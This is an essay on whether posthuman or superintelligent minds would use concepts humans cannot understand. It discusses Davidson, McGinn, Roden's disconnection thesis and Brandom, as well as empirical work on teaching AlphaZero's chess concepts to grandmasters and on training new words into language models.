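*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) attacks a different part of the argument, the step from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative conceptual schemes". It uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples and charges him with equivocation. The word "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, shows why the step is risky. A thing is grue if someone first examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2100 and it is blue. This definition translates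 "grue" into English, but people who naturally sorted things this way would expect emeralds first examined after 2100 to be blue, because every emerald examined so far has been grue.

Speakers who use Goodman's "grue" instead of "green" seem to organize the world differently, though Davidson could say that they merely have odd beliefs about emeralds. Either way, they give little support to the prediction of a total break with existing concepts, since we understand them well enough to bet against their predictions.

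### Thinking about a scheme that we can't think in

In his undated post *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, Colin McGinn agrees with Davidson that the idea of a wholly alien scheme is empty, but his argument is about concepts and doesn't mention what we could translate. He argues that to think about someone's concept of red, I must know what it is a concept of, so I must have the concept of red myself. If I can think about aliens' concepts in this way, I have those concepts, and their scheme isn't alien to me. If I can't, I can still point at an alien and say "its conceptual scheme", but I don't know what I am talking about.

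He concludes only that wholly alien schemes may exist, but that we can't form the idea of one. In a note he goes further and wonders whether even the word "concept" would apply to what goes on in an alien's head.

We can think about a concept by describing what it does, an option between having the concept and merely pointing at it that McGinn's dilemma leaves out. Someone who has never studied topology can know that "Hausdorff space" is a mathematical concept that topologists need to prove certain theorems. McGinn did something similar in 1989 when he argued that some property of the brain, which no human mind can grasp, explains consciousness. He could discuss that property only because he could describe its role. We can think of "whatever concept allows these posthumans to predict earthquakes" in the same way. This description tells us very little about the concept, but more than pointing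 at it would.

The dilemma is stronger against a scheme that has no role we can describe. If we couldn't say that the aliens use it to predict, explain, plan or sort anything, we would have no reason to call it conceptual. McGinn's note is right about that case. But if "concept" doesn't apply to what goes on in the aliens' heads, only psychological terms need have failed, since we can still describe the aliens as having heads.

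### What "untranslatable" could mean for posthumans

The claim that posthuman thought would be untranslatable can mean that posthumans might say things that have no translation into present-day English, that they might say things no human could ever learn to understand, or that what goes on in them might not be thought at all.

Minds after a singularity would probably say some things that have no translation into present English. English speakers in 1600 had no words for enzymes or software, and later speakers borrowed or invented them as needed. If the only obstacle is a gap in present English, humans could learn to understand these minds through study, as Kuhn learned to understand Aristotle's physics.

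We don't know whether some posthuman thoughts would be impossible for any human to learn. Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out once we allow for one-way translation, and Edward's chess example shows that it could happen even with familiar words. But we would share a good deal with Williamson's Martians, just as Nagel's nine-year-olds share a good deal with the adults they can't keep up with. We would need experiments to find out whether today's AI systems already have concepts that nobody can express.

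Davidson's argument is most persuasive when applied to a supposed way of thinking that has nothing in common with ours. If we can't identify anything that posthumans refer to, believe, want or get right, we have no more reason to say that they think than that a thunderstorm does. They might still be doing something for which we have no word, perhaps using Walker's hyperlanguage, but we would then describe them as we describe storms, by their size, heat, movement and effects. Hutter's outsiders are in roughly this position. They can measure only the heat of the computers that a society of software minds runs on, so their psychological vocabulary is of no use to them.

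### Whether a chain of languages could connect us

Even if no posthuman language could be translated directly into ours, a series of intermediate languages might link the two. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian has no English translation because small differences add up, as they do between dialects along a coast. He objects that we would have to know that the Saturnian was translating the Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian.

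We could test this, though. Suppose the Saturnian repeatedly listens to the Plutonian, tells us that a storm is coming, and is right. We would have good evidence that the Plutonian was giving weather reports. But we would also have those reports in English, so Plutonian would not be wholly untranslatable. If the Saturnian then said that the Plutonian had added something it couldn't put in terms we know, we should believe it because of its track record. A chain of translators can therefore give us evidence that we can't translate part of a language, but hardly that we can't translate any of it.

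Posthumans would descend from humans or from human technology, so a chain from us to them would be historical. David Roden includes this descent in his definition of a posthuman and still thinks posthumans might be radically alien. If every generation kept the language of the one before and added to it, present English would survive inside the last language. Nothing guarantees that they would keep it, but people can learn advanced concepts without losing simpler ones, as most people who learn calculus still know how to count.

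Translating later terms into present English is harder than the reverse. Suppose people at each stage define every new term using ten words from the previous stage. Defining a third-stage term in present English then takes 10³ = 1,000 words, which is long but readable. A tenth-stage term takes 10¹⁰, or ten billion. That translation would be exact but too long for anyone to use, since reading it at 200 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 95 years.

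Students learn one stage at a time and treat each new term as a unit, so a mathematician doesn't think of an integral as thousands of words about counting. How far a human could get this way depends on how many stages fit into a lifetime and whether human memory can hold them. But Kuhn argued that some new terms can't be defined in the old vocabulary, so people have to learn them from examples, several terms at once. A learner might get stuck at a stage where the examples depend on patterns that no human can perceive. Enhanced humans could continue from there and report back, but their reports would get vaguer the further they went.

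### Whether the prophecy refutes itself

A person who predicts that no present concept will apply after the singularity has to use present concepts to make the prediction. Davidson noticed a similar problem with the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who claimed that Hopi and English were too different for anyone to "calibrate", yet explained in English what Hopi sentences meant. Hilary Putnam made the same complaint about Kuhn and Feyerabend in 1981, calling it "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then describe them at length.

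Sankey grants that such an argument is incoherent if it expresses a term's meaning in the language that supposedly can't express it. But he shows that Kuhn and Feyerabend avoid this problem, because they claim that a term from one theory can't be translated into the vocabulary of another theory, and they use the rest of English to explain the term. A historian can say in ordinary English what medieval physicists meant by "impetus", the force that was supposed to keep a thrown stone moving, and then show that nobody could define it using only the principles of Newton's mechanics.

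This defense works because only some concepts fail, so the speaker can still rely on the rest of English. Someone who predicts that every concept will fail cannot do this. One such prediction is "After the singularity, minds will be so intelligent that none of our concepts will apply." If it were true, "mind" and "intelligent" would not apply either, so there would be no intelligent minds, and the prediction would be false.

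The prophet could leave out the minds and say only, "None of our concepts will apply." This describes no one, and it is a bit like saying that the formula 1/x has no value at zero, which we can say in ordinary arithmetic without claiming to know a value. Sankey allows for this when he notes that arguments for untranslatability escape the objection if they give no examples. But the arithmetic statement works because "has no value" is true of the formula at zero. If "none of our concepts applies" is true of the future, then at least one of our concepts does apply to it, namely the concept of being beyond all the others.

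Even if someone dismisses that as a trick and makes an exception for this one concept, negative descriptions of the future could still be true. If the future contains no persons and no prices, then "there are no persons there" is a true statement in plain English, and anyone deciding whether to go would want to know it. To avoid this, the prophet has to say that "there are persons" and "there are no persons" would both be wrong, and likewise for "heat", "before" and every other concept. The tenant's copies give us some reason to say this about "person", since the usual inferences conflict there. But we used other ordinary concepts to find that conflict, when we counted the copies and noted that both were awake.

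Any other reason for expecting concepts to fail would also imply that some concepts survive. Vinge expected "self" to fail because minds would copy and merge parts of themselves at high bandwidth, and Yudkowsky thought that game theory might fail because there might be only one agent. If either is right about what will happen, then "copy", "merge" or "one" will still apply after the singularity. Any evidence for the prediction that all concepts will fail would therefore contradict it.

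## David Roden's account of posthumans as descendants who leave human society

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, David Roden (2013) counts a descendant of humans or their technology as posthuman once some technical change lets it live outside human society. Such a sharp break with humanity need not involve any failure of our concepts. Whether we could understand such a being is a separate question, and Roden's answer has changed over the years.

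### Leaving the Wide Human

Posthumans would leave what Roden calls the "Wide Human", the network of people and the languages, tools and institutions that depend on them. A financial market, for example, would stop without people. Something belongs to the network if it needs the network to keep functioning and contributes something in return, as a toothbrush or a pet pig does. People depend on the network too, since they could not multiply large numbers without numerals and a method that somebody taught them.

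Roden also defines descent to cover more than children. A being is a "wide descendant" of humans if a technical process produced it and either part of the Wide Human or an earlier wide descendant caused that process. This includes uploaded minds and AIs designed by other AIs. Nicholas Agar had proposed that enhanced people become posthuman when they can no longer interbreed with ordinary people, but Roden objects that this test is useless for beings that don't reproduce sexually.

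According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if

1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Suppose a company sends mining robots to an asteroid, where they rewrite their own software, learn to build more robots and stop sending ore home. They are posthuman under the first clause, and the robots they build are posthuman under the second. They might still speak English and negotiate prices, so a being can become posthuman without any of our concepts failing. A superintelligence that needed people to run its power stations would still belong to the Wide Human, even if its thoughts were so baffling that our concepts failed to fit it.

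Roden did not always distinguish leaving human society from being beyond our understanding or our values. In an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he used the name "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that posthumans would be beyond our understanding or values. His later definition, based on leaving human society, is easier to apply, since one could check, for example, whether robots still order spare parts from Earth. It must be restricted to agents, because otherwise a discarded phone would count as posthuman once it was no longer useful to us. Roden (2018) makes this restriction explicit in *Disconnection at the Limit*.

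### Thinkers without sentences

One of Roden's examples of a disconnection does put some concepts at risk. It involves propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs and desires whose content a sentence can express, like the belief that Lima is in Peru. Roden imagines descendants who share a "non-symbolic workspace", a rich way of thinking together without language. If it made speech unnecessary, they might lose the culture that lets people form propositional attitudes. They would have exchanged a central human ability for one we have no concept of, so he doesn't call the change an enhancement. They might leave human society gradually, and a few might keep enough language to talk to the people they had left.

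If Roden is right about their psychology, "she believes that Lima is in Peru" would be false of every one of them, but it might still be useful to say. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden quotes Davidson's example of a dog that knows its master is home. The master is also the president of the bank, and Davidson saw no way to settle whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home. People still say that the dog knows its master is home because it helps them predict that the dog will run to the door. Similarly, we might say that the workspace thinkers "want" the harbor cleared before a storm, although no sentence of ours would capture exactly what was going on in them.

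Daniel Dennett would go further and say that if we can predict a great deal of a thing's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, then it really has them. On this view, the concepts of belief and desire would fail completely only if those predictions failed too.

### Why nobody could predict a disconnection

Roden thinks any disconnection would probably be "diachronically emergent", a term he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Nobody can infer such a property from the initial state of the process that produces it, so the only way to find out is to let the process run.

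John Conway's Game of Life shows how this can happen even under simple rules. Squares on a grid switch on or off at each step, depending on how many of their neighbors are on. One pattern of five squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles. People found that number by running the pattern, and anyone who knows the result can now predict what the same five squares will do.

Roden expects disconnections to be like this because they have no precedent and because only a working prototype can prove a new technology feasible. He compares them to the effects of the formal logic that George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed in the nineteenth century. Programming languages build on that work, but he thinks no forecaster at the time could have foreseen its effect on the world. Simulating posthumans in advance might not be safe. He suggests in his earlier abstract that any simulation powerful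 enough to anticipate a disconnection could itself bring about a singularity.

Once a disconnection had happened, people could study it and use what they learned to predict others of the same type. Roden imagines "Posthuman Studies" becoming a real field of research. He concludes that anyone who wants to understand posthumans has an interest in making or becoming posthumans. He offers this as a way out of what he calls the posthuman impasse, in which we ought to evaluate posthumans in advance but apparently can't.

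The first disconnection would help us predict later ones only to the extent that they resembled it. Roden says that the technologies behind disconnections might have little in common, so people who had watched an uploaded mind leave human society might be no better at predicting a synthetic organism. Emergence, like the growth of knowledge, need not remove any of our concepts, and Roden agrees that emergence alone doesn't imply that posthumans would be alien to us.

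### Whether any posthuman would be beyond human understanding

In the 2013 chapter, Roden argued that we have no grounds for thinking that posthumans would be "radical aliens", beings that humans could not understand even under ideal conditions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a radical alien existed, the inability to understand it would be part of the human essence, a property that no human could lack.
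2. Humans have no essence.
3. So there is no fact that makes anything humanly uninterpretable in principle.

Roden supports the second step by pointing out that essences seem to play no part in our best explanations of how living things and societies arise. He agrees with philosophers who regard a species as one large, scattered individual with a history, rather than a type that its members have to match.

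The first step is harder to accept. Every human might be unable to understand some posthuman for ordinary reasons that don't involve a human essence, just as no passenger on a ferry can lift it because it is too heavy for human muscles.

Roden could reply that humans could understand posthumans with sufficiently powerful technology. He counts the technology people think with as part of their minds, and he wrote in an earlier abstract that the only necessary limits on human thought are those that natural laws and physical conditions place on any cognitive technology. But, as with Deutsch's universal explainers, a person altered enough to understand posthumans might no longer be human in the ordinary sense. Roden accepts that anyone "not altered to an equivalent degree" might be unable to understand posthuman thinking. His argument is therefore compatible with no unaltered human ever understanding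 a posthuman.

### Whether every agent must reason as we do

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden defends "unbounded" posthumanism, the view that we can learn what posthuman agents are like only from experience. He rejects "bounded" posthumanism, which holds that all agents must meet certain conditions and that humans can discover these by reflecting on their own agency. On that view, we can know in advance that posthumans would resemble us, because as agents they would meet the same conditions. Roden requires only that an agent have some "functional autonomy", the ability to keep itself going by exploiting its surroundings. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill increases it.

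Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) contains the most detailed case for a bounded view. Brandom holds that having real beliefs requires taking part in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who says "this is red" commits herself to "this is colored", and her listeners keep track of her commitments and what she is entitled to say. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things takes on no commitments. We can describe the parrot as having a belief, but for Brandom that belief depends on the interpreter who ascribes it. Interpreters must have beliefs of their own, or nobody could ascribe any. If Brandom is right, posthumans with real thoughts would have to be speakers who hold one another to rules of inference.

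Reza Negarestani takes a similar line in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, names Brandom, Hegel and Wilfrid Sellars as the book's main influences, and notes that Negarestani had earlier written under the influence of Nick Land, who thought our concepts of reason could not reach beyond human extinction. Like Roden, Negarestani doesn't believe in a human essence. *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* explains that he regards the human as something under construction, and rationality as a set of practices that expose revisions to resistance, such as counterarguments or the chance of being proved wrong. On this view, a mind might replace its body and most of its concepts, but if nothing it did could count as a mistake, we would have no reason to say it was correcting itself rather than merely changing.

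Roden replies to Brandom by asking what makes it true that a group follows one rule rather than another. Brandom says that rules exist because creatures treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect, and he accepts that animals without language must have started this. He gives the example of a ticket-taker who lets in people with tickets. Roden, following the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, objects that this behavior fits many rules. The rule might be that all ticket holders may enter. If every ticket holder so far was born within five miles, it might be that only ticket holders born within five miles may enter. It might even be that nobody may enter, and the ticket-taker is wrong to let anyone in.

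The ticket-taker could settle the matter by thinking "she has a right to come in". But then thought would come before the rules that are supposed to explain it. Brandom could say instead that the correct rule is the one a competent interpreter would choose. He would then have to explain what makes something an interpreter, which he had criticized Dennett for failing to do. Roden concludes that we know too little about interpretation to use it to set limits on possible minds. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests reading parts of Brandom's later work on Hegel as an attempt to deal with this problem.

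Roden has found a gap in Brandom's explanation, but he hasn't shown that anything could think without shared rules. The gap would matter less if experience could support Brandom's claim that all thinkers need them. People knew from experience that children need food long before anybody could explain digestion, but nobody has experience with every possible kind of mind, so Brandom's claim rests on his theory.

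In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden uses music as a counterexample against Negarestani and his ally Ray Brassier. Students of composition learn that a melody should step back after a large leap. David Huron's statistics suggest that composers don't follow this rule, and that melodies just tend to return to the middle of their range. Listeners who expect the step back are right about 70% of the time. Roden infers that such "rules" really describe what listeners expect, and that jazz musicians can improvise freely without obeying any. But a jazz musician also has a language, and the drummer can tell him that he came in a bar late. So the example supports the idea that some skilled action needs no rules, but not that an agent could do without them entirely.

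Other philosophers have looked for limits in the structure of experience, such as the way time seems to flow. According to a review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Roden answers that some of our experience is "dark", meaning that it can affect what we do without helping us describe it. Time seems to flow continuously, but we can't check this by attending to it more closely, just as we can't remember very fine differences in color. If we don't know the structure of our own experience, we can't claim that every mind must share it.

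### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Roden's most extreme example is the "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself without losing the ability to make more. If it hated the taste of milk because of a bad memory, it would find the connections responsible and cut them, whereas a person might need hours of therapy.

In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden argues that a hyperplastic, a being that can alter its own circuits, would have no use for words like "belief" and "desire". He borrows Davidson's premise that every mental event is also a physical event but no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. A hyperplastic therefore could not reliably work out what a change to its circuits would make it believe or want. People normally expect to keep a belief until they find evidence against it, but a hyperplastic's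 next change might delete the belief whatever the evidence. It would have to plan in physical terms. Humans could not interpret hyperplastics by Davidson's method, which works by ascribing beliefs, and Roden concludes that they would be "radically uninterpretable".

This conclusion relies on what hyperplastics *could* do to themselves, but we can often predict that an agent won't do something it could. A postman can count on finding a homeowner's front door, even though she could brick it up any night. A hyperplastic with a long project would have good reason to leave its aims alone, since changing them might wreck the project. Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 essay, which gave Roden the idea of hyperplastics, that self-improving AI systems would try to protect their goals. We might then predict a hyperplastic quite well from its goals. Roden's argument is better suited to a being that altered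 itself constantly and deeply, and in 2018 he conceded that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours. Even for that being, only part of our vocabulary would fail, and Roden himself still describes hyperplastics as agents with an "Agenda".

In a later blog post, which synthetic zerØ quotes, Roden wrote that "we have reason to believe that there might be radical aliens". By this he meant beings that would be "effectively uninterpretable", whereas in the 2013 chapter a "radical alien" was a being that humans could not understand under any conditions, so the two claims don't conflict. Similarly, he wrote in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* that creatures who rely on language could not interpret hyperplastics, but that this would not make hyperplastics uninterpretable altogether. Both of Roden's positions allow that someone might learn to predict a hyperplastic from its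 circuitry without ever finding out what it believed. Roden first used our ignorance of posthumans to argue against people who were sure posthumans would be incomprehensible, and later against people who were sure they would be like us.

Roden's 2018 paper is harder to reconcile with the chapter. In it, he asks why an agent should have to maintain itself, given that a hyperplastic might have no fixed structure to maintain. If we drop that requirement, there could be agents that nobody could recognize as agents. Roden considers the objection that a concept can't cover things to which no one could apply it. He answers that accepting this would leave us with nothing to say about agents except that they are whatever we happen to call agents. He accepts that the disconnection thesis then gives us no way to tell when a disconnection has happened. But in 2013 he had expected people to study posthumans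 once they appeared, and people can't begin to do that unless they can tell that posthumans have arrived. This difficulty affects only the strangest beings Roden considers, since in a case like the mining company's, the company would notice when the ore stopped coming.

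## Evidence that machines use concepts people lack, and attempts to teach them

Unlike Roden's strangest agents, which are imaginary, AlphaZero is a real program that plays chess better than any human. Some researchers have looked inside it for ideas that no human player has, then tried to teach people what they found. Their results bear on whether humans could understand more capable minds. To interpret these results, we need to know what it would take for a machine to have a concept that people lack.

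### What alien content would be

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024), uses "alien content" for the meaning of a system's outputs or internal states when no human thought or sentence has the same meaning. The paper describes an imaginary community where lives are getting shorter and nobody knows why. Officials feed medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic logs into a data-mining system, which identifies a single factor and gives some examples of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite or an undiscovered disease that only needs a name. It might also be a cause that fits none of our categories, in which case we would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

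Even then, we would know that the system was sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't, much as we do with the word "red". With enough examples, people might learn to do the same. Cappelen and Dever also describe a map-making AI that is free to redesign its own methods. Its maps might mix distance, time and politics until nobody could recognize them as maps. Output in plain English could be just as alien. When a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the sentence might not mean what it means when we say it.

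Whether a machine is using a concept people lack depends on what makes a word or an internal state mean what it does, which is the subject of metasemantics. Philosophers have proposed speakers' intentions, shared conventions and causal history. On Saul Kripke's view, for example, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. A language model may have no intentions and take part in no conventions, so if its words mean anything, their meaning may come from something else. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what the language model GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive used to train it, extracts and stores text. That would be an alien metasemantics, in which words get their meaning in a way human words don't, but the sentence could still have its ordinary meaning.

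Without some limit, this idea would let anything mean anything. Someone might claim that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever answer by comparing content to recessions. Creatures who barter and have no banks or jobs could still have a recession if their trade slowed down, but their recession couldn't consist of everyone needing a haircut. Similarly, whatever gives a machine's states their content has to suit the purposes content serves, such as explaining what the machine does or letting us judge whether it got something right. The claim about the rock fails because the position of its crystals serves no such purpose.

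Cappelen and Dever think we may have to ask what makes a certain metasemantics, or theory of what determines meaning, the right one for a machine, then what makes *that* answer right, and so on without end. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that we need this series of questions. He thinks a single general theory could cover what determines meaning in any language, with theories of particular languages as special cases. Even without AI, we can see that theories based on humans are too narrow. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human that comes into existence by chance. Swampman seems to think, although he has no evolutionary history, so a theory that derives all meaning from evolution must be wrong about him.

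If a machine did have alien content, we could not translate it, because nothing we can say would mean the same. Davidson might reply that an interpreter can always find some translation, but Cappelen and Dever point out that his method of interpretation starts from a speaker's beliefs and desires, and a machine may have neither. They suggest two ways to communicate anyway. One is "bridging", or finding a content of our own that does a similar job. For example, "ouch" expresses pain, while "I am in pain" reports it. Only the report can be true or false, but a listener who treats one as the other will seldom be misled.

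The other is "integration", in which people acquire the alien content themselves. If a new word, "gloobish", is defined as "having whatever feature the machine detects when its red light flashes", people who know only this definition can't recognize a gloobish thing without looking at the light. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as "quark" means quarks even when said by someone who only picked up the word from physicists. They are unsure whether people can defer to a machine in this way, since we normally defer to those we think know more than we do, and a machine may not know anything.

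### New words and new kinds of meaning

Eklund would call a language alien if its words were neither names nor predicates nor anything else in our grammar, or if its sentences described the world without being true or false. A word for the factor that was shortening lives would not by itself make a language alien in this sense, because however odd the category, the word would still be a predicate like "green" or Goodman's "grue". In *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's 2024 book of that name, Mahant (2025) similarly distinguishes the unfamiliar, which people can make familiar by studying it, from the alien, to which the categories they would use to study it do not apply.

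A language can look stranger than it is. IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund's short account of the book, mentions a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". That sentence is odd, but it relies on verbs, which are familiar. "Socrates Plato" doesn't look like a sentence, but people could easily adopt the convention that putting two names side by side means their bearers are identical. "Socrates Plato" would then be an ordinary false statement that Socrates is Plato.

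The reverse is also possible, and Eklund considers whether language models are an example. If Noam Chomsky is right, children learn language using inborn structures that serve only that purpose. Language models use general learning methods and huge amounts of text, so their English sentences might have a different underlying structure. Eklund gives this argument little weight, because a general learner could also acquire English with the structure it actually has. He takes the possibility more seriously for a language that such systems developed on their own. He believes alien languages are possible mainly because he has found no good argument against them. That may be enough to defend the possibility, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely any machine is to use such a language.

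He defines *alien structure* as structure in reality that only an alien language can "present". He accepts that we can describe it, and explains how describing differs from presenting with pairs of sentences like "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero". Both sentences are true in the same circumstances, but the second suggests that numbers are objects. If numbers aren't objects, the first matches reality better. Similarly, a sentence of ours might be true of alien structure but match it badly.

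In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) argues that there are no alien languages in Eklund's sense. If angels call something "flurg", we can introduce a word F and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund replies that F would not present the thing as the angels' word does. Richardson then stipulates that F also shares whatever makes "flurg" match reality so well. This seems too easy, and as with "gloobish", we can use the word without knowing much about what it stands for.

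Richardson agrees that we would lack something, but thinks the lack is psychological. *How to Speak an Alien Language* therefore proposes a new definition, on which a language is alien if understanding all of it directly takes mental resources that no human language requires. You understand a sentence directly if you have the thought it expresses when you hear it, and indirectly if you know *that* it has a certain meaning. Someone who has never studied topology can understand "Hausdorff space" only indirectly.

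This definition is more useful here than Eklund's because it suggests an experiment. We could cover the red light and see whether people have learned to pick out gloobish things without it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, McGrath and colleagues reported detecting many human chess concepts in its internal activity in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans did not have.

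For each chess position, a layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each number, so that the product *v·z* measures how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero chooses a plan by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared each plan it chose with weaker ones it had considered, and looked for a *v* with mostly zero weights such that

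v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ comes from the chosen plan and *z*⁻ from a weaker one. Such a *v* tracks something that the chosen plan promotes. With the inequality reversed, it tracks something the plan avoids. To find advanced ideas, they used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves.

Schut and colleagues then tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested the rest for novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct its *v* more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of those remaining. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates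 would survive both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
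| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this split of rises, ties and falls. The gain is then a little under three standard errors from zero instead of seven, which would still be unlikely by chance.

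The cause of the gain is less clear. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. In tests with the earlier version of AlphaZero, the researchers controlled for such general improvement by training another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and that copy improved much less. The human experiment had no such control, because no grandmaster studied random positions.

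One of the concepts illustrates the kind of novelty involved. In one puzzle, the natural move is to bring a bishop to e3. AlphaZero, playing White, first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance has weakened the black king, and a few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. It trades nine points for six by the usual count but ends up with the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and called one of the ideas "not natural".

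Chess players have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens. The new part is knowing when to combine the two, and Schut and colleagues admit that they find it hard to describe what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The concept is a good example of one that people lacked, but it isn't alien in Eklund's sense, and the rules of chess ensure that anyone can write down the moves. It probably isn't alien in Richardson's sense either, since a human seems to have started using it unaided.

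The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers discarded candidate concepts they couldn't teach to a weaker network. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas, or patterns that fitted only one position. But if AlphaZero has concepts that no human could learn, this method would tend to miss them.

The tests on networks also suggest that learning an idea can be much easier than discovering it. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student network did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after roughly 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. So two minds could differ hugely in what they can discover but much less in what they can understand. However, the student had the same design as its teacher, and humans would not share a superintelligence's design.

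### Coining words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example because they had no words for the concepts they had found. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin words for machine concepts. They grant that a long description in ordinary English might capture any such concept. But if we had no word for a house and had to describe one every time, we would find it hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses.

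Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training changes only the new word's list. Training continues until requests containing the word tend to get the kind of answer the researchers have chosen. For example, when asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Google's model Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7. Even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, while ten truly random guesses would have had a 69% chance. Adding a word trained to mean something like "diverse" made the guesses much more varied. In this example, though, the machine was learning a human concept.

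In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to learn a concept from Gemma. The model scored its own answers out of five, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense averaged 3.8, and "extremely not" good ones averaged 3.2. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The experiment therefore showed that Gemma often gives refusals low scores, which is useful to know but easy to say in existing English.

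A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked the model what its new words meant. Seven words trained for simple qualities, such as flattery and brevity, closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. When the words were replaced with the model's own explanations of them, long explanations closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

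One of those synonyms was "lack", which Gemma generated for a word that the researchers had trained to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a "machine-only synonym", because no human would expect it to mean "short".

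People already have the concept in this case, brevity, and only the label is strange. The case still supports Cappelen and Dever's warning that a machine may use an English word in a way we don't expect. The transfer between models is weaker evidence of a shared machine language than it may seem, since Google makes both models and they may have learned the association from similar text.

The same researchers also trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable. This comes closer to a concept that people lack, because we can define the word but would have trouble sorting answers by it. Gemini plays the same role here as the red light in the "gloobish" example.

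### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

The word "lack" worked on two models, and some researchers think that capable models in general come to represent the world in similar ways. If the world itself leads models to certain concepts, a superintelligence might share many of ours without being taught them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues named this idea the "Platonic representation hypothesis". They tested whether the pictures a vision model treated as most similar had captions that a language model also treated as most similar. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

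Later evidence on whether models represent things in similar ways is mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system, without matched pairs, to convert one text model's numerical representations of passages into another's, which would hardly be possible if the two models arranged passages in unrelated ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić reported that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks are no more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in overall arrangement disappeared, but models still tended to place the same items close together.

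Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim don't expect larger models to converge on human concepts. They point out that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, for reasons nobody can follow. They also argue that once machines surpass people, further progress must widen the gap between machine and human concepts, because people don't yet know how to do what the machines can do. That doesn't seem to follow, since a machine can surpass us by applying familiar concepts faster and more consistently, as a pocket calculator does with addition.

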